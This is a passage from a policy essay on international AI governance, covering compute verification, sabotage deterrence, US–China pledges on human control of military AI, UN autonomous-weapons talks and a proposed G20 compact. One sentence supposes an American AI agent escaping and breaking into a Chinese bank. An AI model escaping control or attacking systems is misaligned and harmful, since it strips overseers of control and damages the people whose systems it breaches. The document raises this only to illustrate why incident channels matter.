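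In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a way to check whether developers were obeying limits on AI training. Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training, and an inspector would later rerun parts of it and check that the results matched the snapshots. Inspectors would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could do forbidden training on undeclared machines. Both governments would have to trust the hardware that takes the snapshots, however, and each would worry about what the other's inspectors learned.

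A finished model is a computer file, so it is far harder to control than the training that produced it. Anyone who has the file can copy it to another building or country. Training a small model takes too few chips to attract attention, and better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given ability. If that number halved every year, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 3,000 in five years. The parties would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power, or it would gradually allow the systems it was meant to stop.

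Military use is probably the hardest thing to verify. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may look the same as one that does not, because the difference can be a few lines of software that a commander could change the day after an inspection. Inspectors would face the same problem in nuclear command. They could count missiles in their silos, but they could hardly observe a president's deliberations to check whether anyone questioned the computer's advice.

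Verification is therefore weakest where states need it most. A single autonomous drone may win a battle and adds very little to the risk of global catastrophe, so states choosing such weapons are closest to the first row of the table, where each is tempted to race whatever the other does. An agreement between them could last only if violations were likely to be detected, and there is hardly any chance of detecting violations that involve battlefield software. If Cohen is right about the danger of superintelligence, states deciding whether to build it are closer to the other rows. They would need less assurance that others were complying, and they could get more of it by monitoring chips and data centres.

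Some people want Britain to specialise in AI verification. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* argues that the AI Security Institute could begin by joining existing projects. Its author, writing as tomsmilton, founded Amodo, a Sheffield research company that works on verification, and he admits that the company would benefit. Verification is still a sensible use of British money, because a country that does not build the leading models may find it easier to persuade the United States and China to accept its instruments. However, Beijing may not regard a close American ally as neutral.

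### Threatening sabotage instead

States that cannot agree on limits might impose them on each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter superintelligence projects by threatening to disable them. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in something like this position. The sabotage might start with tampering with a training run, then move on to power supplies or cooling systems, and finally to the data centres themselves. They want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

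This approach is attractive because states don't have to sign an agreement or admit inspectors. They don't even have to agree about the danger, because each holds back for fear of losing its investment.

However, the threat deters racing only if sabotage would leave the racer worse off than holding back. In the first row of the table, racing alone is worth 0.8. If sabotage only put the racer back level with its rival, the racer would lose nothing by trying, since the worst it could get would be the 0.5 it started with. If sabotage also destroyed equipment worth 0.2, it would have to succeed more than 60% of the time to make racing worth less than holding back.

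Critics doubt that states could count on such a success rate, or know when to act. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that governments may not see a rival's progress clearly enough, and that sabotage may not stop it. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), focused on the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress. A software breakthrough may leave nothing for a satellite to photograph, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss the one that mattered.

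The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under this scheme a state has to strike first, based on an estimate, against a rival that may have nuclear weapons. Better monitoring would make that less dangerous, but it would also make an ordinary agreement easier to verify. Sabotage is therefore a weak substitute for verification, because it depends on much of the same information. It is more convincing as a penalty for breaking an agreement than as a replacement for one.

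### What the great powers have promised

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had said so together. The promise was easy to make because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and it covered much less than the prohibition on AI in nuclear command that the Lords committee had wanted. Nobody can verify that either country is keeping the promise, but that may matter less when a state would be foolish to break it whatever its rival did (see the third row of the table).

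The two governments have talked more often since, although Trump rejected calls for wider cooperation with China on AI safety. AI came up during his visit to Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits that meeting with making the two countries' approach to the subject more pragmatic. Xi visited Washington in September. According to China's account of the talks, as described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse.

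Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports a more practical result of that summit. The two countries agreed on a way to communicate about AI-related incidents, with a meeting on AI planned for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, a telephone call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. Witnesses had described to the Lords the danger of one side misreading the other in a crisis. A channel like this addresses that danger without needing inspectors, though it does not limit either side's weapons.

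Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This pledge covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. A person who approves a list of 500 targets in an hour is involved, and Bessent did not explain what made an action major. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

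Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips only that Monday. Such an agreement can coexist with competition, as missile treaties did with the Cold War arms race. But so far the United States and China have agreed only on measures that slow neither country down.

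### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Talks on autonomous weapons have lasted much longer and produced less. Governments have held them in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons, and a formal group of experts took over in 2017. In its answer to the Lords, the British government preferred this forum to a new treaty. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block further steps. Its latest mandate was to work out the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026.

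Countries that want a treaty have turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to four. In November 2025 one of its committees voted for a further resolution by 156 to five. Russia and the United States both voted against it, though the United States had supported the 2023 resolution. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a binding treaty by 2026. He was still calling for controls in July 2026, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Tanner and colleagues.

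The majority of countries could write a treaty without those that object, as happened with landmines. The treaty would put pressure on the rest and might make some weapons disreputable, but it would not limit an arms race between states that refused to sign.

A separate series of summits on military AI began in The Hague in February 2023, and support has dwindled since. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a short call for responsible use at the first meeting. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. Britain signed, but the United States and China did not. None of these documents is binding. The great powers seem to have become warier of even general principles, at least when smaller countries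 help to write them.

### The G20 and the "Manchester Compact"

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. In September 2026, Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact", built on the four principles he had put to MPs that day. The government promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December, and offered other countries the institute's help in testing models (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Ministers want the international agreement to come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement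 on AI regulation* (2026).

If Britain waits for an agreement before passing its own law, and the agreement never comes, it will have neither. But a British law alone would do little about the race between the United States and China, and Burnham may think he has one good chance to do more.

A White House official had already said, before a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, that the United States would press members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, points out that this objection is about procedure, since Washington was asking countries not to set up anything that could write rules, without offering rules it preferred. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

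Burnham's compact might survive this objection, because independent experts could check developers through existing national institutes, without a new body. The United States also has a voluntary scheme, under an order of June 2026, which lets developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The objection would rule out an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear material, and without such a body each government would be reporting on its own companies.

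The G20 may suit a modest agreement better than an ambitious one. It deals mainly with economics and cannot compel anyone. Turobov (2025) analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. He takes this as evidence that cooperation need not follow the logic of great-power rivalry. It may equally show that the members got along by leaving out the subjects on which they are rivals.

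China has meanwhile been building its own institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Tanner and colleagues see as part of an alternative structure for governing AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest machines, and an organisation without it could do little to limit that share. Chatham House has pointed out that Britain's plans also depend on both the United States and China.

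Rivals may not agree to limits until something goes badly wrong. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that a crisis could open the way to global coordination, citing Chernobyl as a precedent. The Soviet government had kept nuclear accidents secret for decades before the reactor exploded in April 1986, but by September it had joined other countries in adopting a convention that requires states to notify one another of accidents whose radiation might cross a border. The new American and Chinese channel for AI incidents is a limited version of the same idea, and diplomats could draft a fuller one now so that it is ready if a crisis comes. Governments were still able to negotiate after Chernobyl, but waiting for a crisis is a poor plan for the kind of catastrophe that Cohen described, because nobody would be left to negotiate.

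Witnesses answering the Commons business committee's call for evidence on a global AI convention for 2027 will have to decide what the convention should limit. If it capped the largest training runs, inspectors could check compliance by examining chips and buildings, which would give the United States and China some reason to believe that the other was keeping to the cap. A general promise to keep people in control would be much easier to sign, but no government could tell whether its rival was honouring it.
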